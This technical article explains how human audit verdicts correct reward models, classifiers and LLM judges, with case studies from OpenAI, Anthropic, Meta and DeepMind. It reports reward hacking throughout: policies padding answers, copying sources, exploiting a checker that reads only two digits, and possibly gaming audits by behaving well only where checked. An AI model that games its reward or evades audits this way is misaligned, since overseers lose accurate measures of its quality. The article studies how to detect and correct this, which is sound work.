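# Feeding human audit verdicts back into reward models and automated classifiers

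## How human audits correct an automated judge

An automated judge is a program that scores an AI model's outputs in place of a person. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgments to give each output a numerical score. A classifier sorts outputs into categories such as spam and not spam. A language model can also grade another model's work by following instructions in a prompt. For code, a test suite runs the program and records whether it passes. Each of these is a proxy, meaning a substitute for the judgment developers would make themselves if they had time to read every output. Researchers use the word "policy" for the model whose outputs the proxy scores.

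The policy produces outputs, the proxy scores all of them, and people audit a few. Their verdicts are then used to correct the scores or the proxy itself. If the policy is still in training, it learns from the corrected scores and starts producing different outputs, which the proxy then has to score. This loop predates the chatbots it is now used for. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran a version of it at OpenAI on GPT-2, collecting new human judgments while the policy trained and periodically retraining the reward model on them.

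Ordinary labels are collected before there is a proxy to check, whereas an audit examines outputs the proxy has already evaluated. For a task about writing style, for example, Ziegler and colleagues had contract workers pick the best of four pieces of text 5,000 times, and built the reward model from those choices. In an audit, someone chooses the cases at random or by a rule, and the auditor usually has more time, expertise or information than a labeller would. From the auditor's verdict, the developer learns both whether the output was good and whether the proxy evaluated it correctly.

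*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a policy trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, which are checked by programs that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. A researcher with graduate training in the relevant areas independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs. Of the 101 that the checkers had accepted, 99 were valid; of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs was therefore 2.0%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The team audited the checkers' decisions rather than their code because reading the code was slow and subjective, and the training reward depends only on the decisions.

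### Four uses of a verdict

The most modest use is to measure the proxy. A judge's pass rate is not the share of good answers, because the judge lets some bad ones through and turns some good ones away. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

share of good answers = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

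Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Audits provide estimates of both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, prediction-powered inference. This method averages how much the judge's marks exceed the auditors' marks on the audited cases, then subtracts that average from the judge's pass rate.

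Both corrections need enough human verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items, citing evidence that with very few labels prediction-powered inference can do worse than the human labels alone. Even with plenty of labels, calibrating a judge often doesn't reduce the amount of human labelling needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to a multiple-choice exam, and used the answer key as the truth in place of a human auditor's verdicts. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than auditing answers at random in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings on a second exam with images.

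When most answers are right, a judge can look accurate by accepting nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct auditing. Choi and colleagues audited directly with 200 labels, spread in proportion over groups of answers that GPT-5.5 had given with similar confidence, and estimated the model's true accuracy of 80.54% with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points.

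Measurement repairs the number in the developer's report and nothing else. The proxy keeps making the same mistakes, and training keeps rewarding them.

A second use is to overwrite the score on the audited case before the policy learns from it. Done naively, this achieves little: if audits reach one output in ten, nine in ten of the wrong answers that the proxy accepted keep their reward. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a method that gives the audited cases extra weight. The training signal is

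g + V(Y − g)/p

where g is the proxy's score (after recalibration), Y is the verified outcome, p is the chance that the case gets audited, and V is 1 if the audit took place and 0 if it did not. Take a wrong answer that the proxy scores at 1 when the truth is 0, with one case in ten audited. The audited copy gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, nine unaudited copies keep their 1, and the average over the ten is 0, which is correct. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting: dividing each audited case by its chance of selection so that the sample stands for the whole.

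The correction makes the averages right but doesn't change the proxy, which will pass the same answer again. Outputs that had no chance of an audit get no correction. When the audit probability p is small, a single verdict has a very large effect on the policy, even if the verdict is mistaken.

Retraining goes further, because it changes the proxy. The developer adds the verdicts to the proxy's training data and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it scores. A correction can then spread from the audited answer to unaudited ones that resemble it. But the developer can't be sure which resemblance the network will pick up, because many scoring rules fit the same set of verdicts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists as a fundamental limitation that reward models can generalise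 badly even from correctly labelled data. Retraining also does little about types of error that no auditor has yet found.

With language-model judges, human audits have a fourth use, which is to rewrite the written criteria the judge works from. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) automates the rewriting for a task in which experts comment on documents. In each round, a language model receives the comments generated under the current criteria, the experts' own comments, the judge's reasoning and the criteria themselves. It narrows criteria that are too broad, adds missing concerns and keeps what already matches the experts, and the next round tests the result. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that this kind of editing can address: gaps in coverage, several qualities combined in one criterion, criteria that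 favour the wrong answer, and near-duplicates that count the same thing twice. Anyone can read the revised criteria, which is an advantage over revised weights.

But rewriting a judge's instructions only works if the judge follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the shortfall may come from bad reversals despite the researchers' manual check. Even so, a developer who edits a judge's instructions after an audit should audit again to see whether the edit had any effect.

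### Training a reward model, and training against it

Retraining has the longest history of any use of audit verdicts, and it depends on how reward models learn. They usually learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

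The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation. If the reward model assigns scores r(A) and r(B) to two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the comparisons, the average of

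loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and the update is small. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and a much larger update moves the two scores towards the right order. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. An audit verdict of "this answer is wrong" therefore does not fit the loss on its own, and the developer has to pair the failed answer with a better one to the same prompt. Alternatively, the developer can use what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from single right-or-wrong labels to predict the probability that an answer is correct.

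Once the reward model exists, it takes the place of the human. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers seldom use the raw score alone. Ziegler and colleagues trained on

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy in training gives to that answer, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start pays a charge of about 3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Hence the name KL penalty. Lambert describes it as the most popular brake of its kind, present in most implementations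 as of 2026.

The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the text coherent. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the text the reward model learned from, where the scores are still meaningful. However, the penalty contains no information about which answers are good, so it is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

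This leads to overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy's score while true quality stalls or falls. Early on, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to give a better answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation then moves the policy into regions where the proxy had little training data and its score depends on surface features that used to accompany quality. In a familiar example, human raters tended to favour longer answers, reward models picked up the pattern, and policies learned to pad. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy also scores well on new examples, but the proxy is a faulty measure of quality.

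Detecting overoptimisation requires comparing the proxy with a better measure, and paying people to provide one throughout training is expensive. Many experiments therefore use a larger "gold" reward model in place of the human auditor, a set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* credits to Gao and colleagues in 2023. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead uses a task in which a program can compute exactly how faithful an explanation is. One of its proxies gave near-perfect reward during training while the true reward fell away from it. Another checked only the final decision word, which faithful and unfaithful explanations share. In a test before training, it picked the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

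### A judge that gets worse without changing

The effect can be large. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and 5% of bad ones, and half of the policy's answers are bad at launch. Training against the judge then shifts the mix to 30% good, 60% bad but accepted, and 10% rejected.

| | At launch | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, accepted | 50% | 30% |
| Bad answers, accepted | 2.5% | 60% |
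| Bad answers, rejected | 47.5% | 10% |
| Judge's pass rate | 52.5% | 90% |
| Judge is right on | 97.5% | 40% |
| Share of accepted answers that are bad | 4.8% | 66.7% |
| Share of bad answers that get through | 5% | 86% |

The judge did not change during training and would still give the same ruling on the same answer. But the 5% was an average over the kinds of bad answer that the launch policy wrote, not a fixed property of the judge. Training made the policy write more of the kinds that the judge passes. A bad answer that the judge passes is an accepted error, and researchers call such answers hacks once training has taught the policy to produce them. A developer watching only the pass rate would see it rise from 52.5% to 90% and conclude that training was going well.

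Old audits do not correct the new pass rate. With the launch figures for sensitivity (100%) and specificity (95%) and the new pass rate of 90%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of (0.90 + 0.95 − 1)/0.95, or 89% good answers, when the true share is 30%. Lee and colleagues show that their correction, unlike prediction-powered inference, remains valid when the proportion of good answers changes. But their result assumes that the judge passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad answers as it did during calibration, and optimising against the judge reliably breaks that assumption.

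Fresh verdicts help correct the estimate. In a new random sample of 100 outputs, an auditor would expect to find about 60 bad answers that the judge passed. Subtracting 60 points from the 90% pass rate gives the right answer, 30%. The Rogan-Gladen formula also centres on 30% with fresh figures, but its estimate is now very noisy. Its variance is multiplied by one over the square of the gap between the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it passes. That gap has shrunk from 0.95 to 0.14, so the multiplier has risen from about 1.1 to 49. At this point the developer would do better to ignore the judge and use only the auditor's verdicts.

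The example borrows its division of outputs into correct, accepted-but-wrong and rejected from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which reports a real training run that went further. The researchers trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using an automated checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them, so copying the hint earned full reward. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers planted the loophole and made it easy to find, so the result is a poor guide to how far accuracy would fall in ordinary training. The direction of the change matches their theory. The reward depends on the total share of answers accepted, whether they are correct or hacks, and as hacks make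 up more of the accepted answers, they also tend to make up more of what the next update reinforces.

Moya and colleagues also prove that more careful logging would not have solved the problem. They compare two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are not. Training is identical in both, as are the logs of prompts, answers, scores and gradients, so no monitor that reads only those logs can distinguish them. Information about correctness has to come from outside the checker, such as from an audit. It also has to be collected repeatedly because of drift, the change over time in how well a proxy agrees with human verdicts. Netflix's weekly human review of an automated judge is one routine for catching drift.

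These corrections depend heavily on the audits, which carry three risks of their own. First, if training responds to audit results, the policy may learn to game them by behaving well only in the kinds of cases that get audited, or by writing answers that auditors like. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them higher ratings. Second, the audited cases may be unrepresentative. An auditor who looks mainly at a model's low-confidence outputs will miss its high-confidence errors, and verdicts gathered that way, which statisticians call selective labels, misrepresent the outputs nobody checked. Third, the verdict may be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A mistaken verdict counts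 as much as a correct one when it is used in the error estimate, the training signal, the reward model's data or the judge's instructions.

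## Reward models retrained on fresh human labels at OpenAI and Anthropic

A reward model trained on GPT-2's original writing has no training examples resembling what GPT-2 writes after two million practice answers. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI collected human labels throughout training in 2019, and a team at Anthropic made this a weekly routine in 2022. The labels were quick comparisons by paid workers rather than careful audits, but like audit verdicts, they applied to outputs that the reward model had already shaped. The models are long obsolete and their scores are little guide to current systems, but the procedures are still in use and some of the mistakes are still easy to make.

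### Labels tied to training progress

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million episodes, an episode being one prompt and one answer. They fixed in advance how many labels they wanted by each point in the run:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here n is the number of episodes so far, N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, and N is the total number of labels. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so halfway through the run the labellers should have supplied 75% of the remaining N − N₀ labels. If they fell behind, training paused until they caught up. To make pauses rare, the system kept at least 1,000 questions in the labellers' queue.

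The team trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times at evenly spaced label counts, which put about half of the retraining in the first 30% of the run. Each time, they discarded the previous reward model, attached a randomly initialized output layer to the original GPT-2 network, and trained it for one pass through all the labels collected so far, weighting old and new labels equally.

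Some labels were also used to track progress. At a steady rate, labellers saw two answers from the original model alongside two from the current policy. Their choices gave a running estimate, independent of the reward model's scores, of how often they preferred the policy's answers.

For simple style tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully, the fresh labels made no difference. With 5,000 labels, a policy trained online (on labels collected during training) and one trained offline (on labels for the original model's outputs only) each won about half of their comparisons. Fresh labels did help with summarisation, where the online policy with 60,000 labels won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. These figures are noisy because repeating each run with human labellers would have cost too much. For example, on Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat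 one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the extra labels are unlikely to have done harm.

### How the labellers rewarded copying

The summarisation policies mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers disagreed with the labellers, and OpenAI's account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the human summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

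The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so the policy became more accurate. The researchers found 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 on each for the original model. But spotting copied text is the fastest way to check accuracy, and labellers wanted to work fast. OpenAI describes their rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it." Using the first three sentences of the source as the summary beat the trained policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

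Retraining could not have fixed this, because the reward model was predicting its labellers' choices, and more labels from the same people would have taught it the same preference.

Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which made poor labelling harder to catch. The contractor, Scale AI, tested its labellers by mixing in questions with known answers, but it had built those questions from the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, the test questions stopped resembling the real ones, so an attentive labeller could have told them apart. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. When picking the best of four summaries, where chance agreement is 25%, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time.

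In another run, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy wrote fluent text of the kind labellers rated lowest. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and soon the policy wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and the labellers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line.

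OpenAI then gave up continuous collection. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) alternated between collecting a large batch of comparisons and retraining on all the data so far. The slower pace left time to train labellers, answer their questions and monitor their agreement with the researchers. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Training only on Reddit posts, where simple copying makes for poor summaries, was another safeguard.

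### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the batch approach to a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the assistant and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The team used these choices to train a reward model, which it called a preference model.

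This model was least reliable on high-scoring replies, which are the ones training pushes the policy to produce. When the researchers looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They said this was because good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores.

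To see the consequences without paying for more human evaluation, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. It then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model supplying the reward scored the policy higher than the other did. The true overestimate may have been larger, because models trained on the same workers' choices can share errors.

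To fix this, the team collected more labels for high-scoring replies, where the preference model had little data. In each round, crowdworkers compared replies from the team's best policies, which tended to score highly because they were trained to. The team added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models and policies from scratch. Because reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, the team deployed several snapshots at once. It updated the models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 online comparisons. The KL penalty was so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary, so keeping the reward accurate depended mostly on the new labels.

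Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online model to one trained on the earlier, static data. But the online model had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison with equal settings and equal amounts of data:

| | Static run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of the initial model's replies | about 44,000 | about 15,000 |
| Comparisons of replies picked by an early preference model, usually from 16 candidates | none | about 15,000 |
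| Comparisons of online policies' replies | none | about 15,000 |

Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy from the mixed run, so labels on better replies were more useful than the same number of labels on the initial model's replies. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from replies picked by a fixed preference model. Bai and colleagues also thought the crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, which would have favoured the later labels.

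Even after the online rounds, the preference model predicted higher win rates than the policies achieved with crowdworkers. Much of the gap arose because the policy was trained to add one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the human tests the competing models had written all the earlier replies too. The final preference model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the initial model, 70% from the picked replies and 67% from the online policies.

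The online rounds also covered only helpfulness. For harmful requests, the team had asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful reply, to explore the assistant's weaknesses. The resulting labels rarely showed what a thoughtful answer to such a request looks like. Earlier policies had learned to score well simply by recommending therapy or professional help at any sign of distress. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because workers were not being asked to choose the best reply.

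As at OpenAI, the labels reflected the labellers' weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

### How quickly a reward model goes stale

Regular retraining soon became ordinary practice. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, labellers much more often rated two replies as nearly equal or said they were unsure.

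Meta later measured how reward models perform between updates, while training chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how each reward model performed on batches of labels from before and after it was trained. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's scores matched the annotator's choice. Guessing would give 50%.

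| Labels used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Up to October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Up to November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Up to December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Within a month, a reward model's accuracy on pairs fell from 72.5% to 57.2%. Retraining restored its accuracy with almost no loss on older batches. Users and product features changed between batches along with the chat model, so the table measures drift from all causes together.

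Retraining did not prevent overoptimisation either. The reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version of the chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a live test. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Updating after every 64 choices

A reward model retrained monthly or weekly is out of date for most of the interval. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to continuous updating in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 answers and the system sends one pair for labelling. The reward model takes a small training step on the 64 choices. The policy then takes a step using the updated reward model, followed by another on 64 new prompts that need no labels. Neither model restarts from scratch.

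Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. To choose one for labeling, the system uses 100 small networks added to the reward model, each started from different random weights, that predict which answer in a pair will win. It sends the pair on which their predictions vary most, since that label should be the most informative. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Selecting pairs this way can miss a mistake that all 100 networks share. An audit that checks only low-confidence outputs has a similar weakness.

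Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping early or training more slowly avoided the collapse, but the policy ended up weaker. Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse, though the training signal suggests a cause. For an answer Y compared with an answer Y′, the signal is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, Y gets +0.2 and Y′ gets −0.2, so training pushes the worse answer down as hard as it pushes the better one up. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why this can be dangerous when a policy learns from answers it did not just generate. Pushing good answers up has a natural limit, because the policy can only come to match them, but pushing bad answers down has no limit and eventually wrecks the model without safeguards. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024)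 also found that learning from rejected answers requires a KL penalty, while learning from accepted ones does not. The DeepMind algorithm has such a penalty, but it ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights, so it may not prevent gradual deterioration.

The DeepMind team's fix, the "affirmative nudge", adds a small positive constant to every signal. With a hypothetical nudge of 0.05, the two answers above would get +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still learns which answer is better, but the downward push is weaker, and the collapse disappeared without lowering the learning rate. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar constant for policies learning from another policy's answers, and shows that adding it amounts to training against a more pessimistic reward model. If that carries over, the nudge would also offset some of the reward model's overestimates.

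With the nudge and the choice of informative pairs, training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training on 200,000. However, the offline method labels only the initial model's answers, and developers had improved on that years earlier. Periodic retraining also beat it in the same experiments, so a developer who already retrains regularly would reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten. The paper's projected thousandfold reduction at a million labels depends on extrapolating the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

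The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, rather than from people, and the experiment treats them as correct. The same model also determined the final win rates, so any errors learned from its labels would have counted as success. Unlike the labellers who rewarded copying, it applied one fixed standard, answered immediately and had no incentive to rush. Collecting 20,000 labels from people in groups of 64 would take more than 300 rounds, or about six and a half days of waiting at the 30-minute turnaround of 2019. Most developers could accept that wait, but they would have to check the quality of each group of labels within its half hour, which OpenAI and its contractor could not do reliably.

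## Four rounds of reward-model retraining in a controlled experiment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models while their labellers, instructions and products were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much the retraining itself achieved. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated retraining in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a small simulation where they could change one thing at a time. They asked whether retraining cures overoptimisation, postpones it, or swaps one exploited error for another. Retraining greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and the benefit depended on what the researchers carried over from earlier rounds.

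### The set-up

The policy was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, which the researchers had first trained to imitate example answers. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human labellers. It picked the better answer in each pair and also scored the finished policies, so a "true score" here is a score from this larger model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had used the same stand-in for single-round experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

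Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The stand-in auditor chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices, starting from the same base network every time.
4. They trained a policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, using a separate set of instructions.

The experiment had four rounds and used eight random seeds for most configurations, though one configuration had only four. Running one configuration with one seed took about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for the stand-in auditor to score the results, which helps explain why the models were so small.

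The set-up made overoptimisation easy because the KL penalty took only 0.02 points of reward from a policy at a KL divergence of 200. That is a long way from the starting model. In an answer at the 256-token limit, each token would be, on average, about 2.2 times as likely as it was at the start.

In the first round, true scores rose, then collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the size of the fall is more informative than the sign of the score. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original checkpoint kept positive scores even at high KL, regardless of the labels used to train their reward models. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. After four rounds, a small gap between proxy and true scores remained in every configuration.

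### What to keep from earlier rounds

By the fourth round the researchers had 4,000 labels, and they compared training the reward model on all 4,000, on only the newest 1,000, and on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Training on all the labels gave the highest true scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest labels.

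Pooling requires no extra labels because it reuses ones the developer has already paid for. It makes reward-model training take longer each round, but this is usually a small part of the total training time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports timings for a different experiment, in which training the reward model took 42 minutes and training the policy took 507.

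The comparisons suggest that both fresh labels and more labels help. A fourth-round reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 labels avoided the first round's collapse, even though the first-round model had been trained on the same number. Pooling beat sampling although both drew on every round, so quantity also mattered. But Wolf and colleagues did not test a single round with 4,000 labels on the original policy's answers, so it is unclear how much a larger first batch alone would have achieved. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, and their results suggest that a mixture from several stages is better than labels from only the first.

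*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a reason to pool labels across rounds. It describes RLHF as a game in which one player fits a reward model to all the human data so far, and the other trains the policy that scores highest under that model. The goal is a reward model that stays accurate even when a policy is optimized against it. If the first player discarded old labels, the second could return to hacks that those labels had ruled out. This is a particular risk when the policy restarts each round, because it begins by writing the original kind of answer again, and a reward model trained only on the newest labels may have seen few such answers.

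The researchers also tried keeping old reward models and combining them with the newest one, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging the networks' weights to make a single model. Taking the lowest score is meant to stop hacks that work on only some of the models. If padding earns 3 points from the first reward model and −1 from a later one that has learned to penalise it, averaging still gives it 1 point, while taking the lowest score gives it −1. But a good answer also gets a low score if just one reward model underrates it.

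With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these combinations clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average and the minimum both improved substantially and came close to pooled labels by the fourth round. Both take a lot of compute, because every earlier reward model has to score every answer during training. The ranking changed with a modest increase in size, so it may not hold for reward models with billions of parameters.

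The safest choice was to restart the policy from the original checkpoint each round, as Anthropic had done in its weekly updates. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimised again in the second round. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models were by then being trained on newer labels.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes writes, so a better reward model does little to improve a policy that almost always writes the same bad answer. Similar answers also make poor training pairs, because choosing between two answers that use the same hack does not teach the reward model that the hack is bad.

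A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights. Average scores then improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover. Restarting discards whatever the policy learned correctly and limits how far it can improve in one round. A developer who wants to continue from the last policy should therefore stop each round before true quality falls, which requires audits during training.

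### Why more rounds may not finish the job

Ideally, the process would end with a reward model that no longer changes when the developer trains a policy on it, collects labels on that policy's answers and retrains. Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later tested on. Known results guarantee steady convergence to such an end point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's outputs.

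Reinforcement learning often violates that condition. Suppose a reward model gives bulleted answers 2.01 points and plain paragraphs 2.00. A strongly optimised policy will use bullets nearly every time. If retraining lowers the bulleted score to 1.99, the policy can switch almost entirely to paragraphs, and most of the newest labels then describe a style it no longer uses. The rounds might still settle in practice, as they mostly did here, but the theory does not guarantee it.

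### What average scores hide

The usual test for overoptimisation compares the average proxy score with the average true score. These averages can be close even when the proxy and true scores differ widely on the few top-scoring answers that training favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy it favours. They then estimated

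MMD² = S(proxy, proxy) + S(true, true) − 2 × S(proxy, true)

where S is the average similarity between scores drawn from the two sets named. Two equal scores have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions match, the terms cancel and the result is about 0. If the proxy gives a cluster of unusually high scores and the auditor does not, the proxy's cluster has few close neighbours among the true scores, and the MMD rises.

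The MMD rose at high KL in all four rounds, fastest in the first. In the later rounds the average scores were much closer together, but the distributions still diverged as the policy moved beyond the kinds of answers in the reward model's training data. A developer who looked only at averages would have overestimated how well the retrained reward model would hold up under further training.

The MMD can also miss serious errors, because it ignores which answer received which score. If the proxy gives two kinds of answer +1 and −1 and the auditor gives them −1 and +1, they disagree completely, but the two distributions are identical and the MMD is 0. Rescaling also hides any inflation that affects all the proxy's scores equally. In the final round, reward models trained on only the newest labels had a consistently low MMD but produced worse policies than models trained on pooled labels. A developer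 who has both scores for the same answers can check agreement more directly by taking pairs that the proxy scores highly and counting how often the auditor ranks them the same way.

### Reweighting old labels

New labels cost money and delay training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* describes a way to update a reward model without new labels, by giving more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the policy's current outputs.

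The argument for retraining the reward model starts from a limit on what it can learn. Suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each extra word. If the original policy's answers are nearly all between 50 and 150 words, the best line slopes upwards. A million more labels on similar answers would estimate that slope more precisely, but the line would still slope upwards. Once the policy starts writing 300-word answers, the best line for its outputs slopes downwards.

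Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth everywhere. The best setting then depends on the cases the model will be used for. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but the same applies to them if they cannot reproduce human judgment exactly.

If a few of the old answers did run to 300 words, the developer could count them more heavily. For a comparison between answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

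w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

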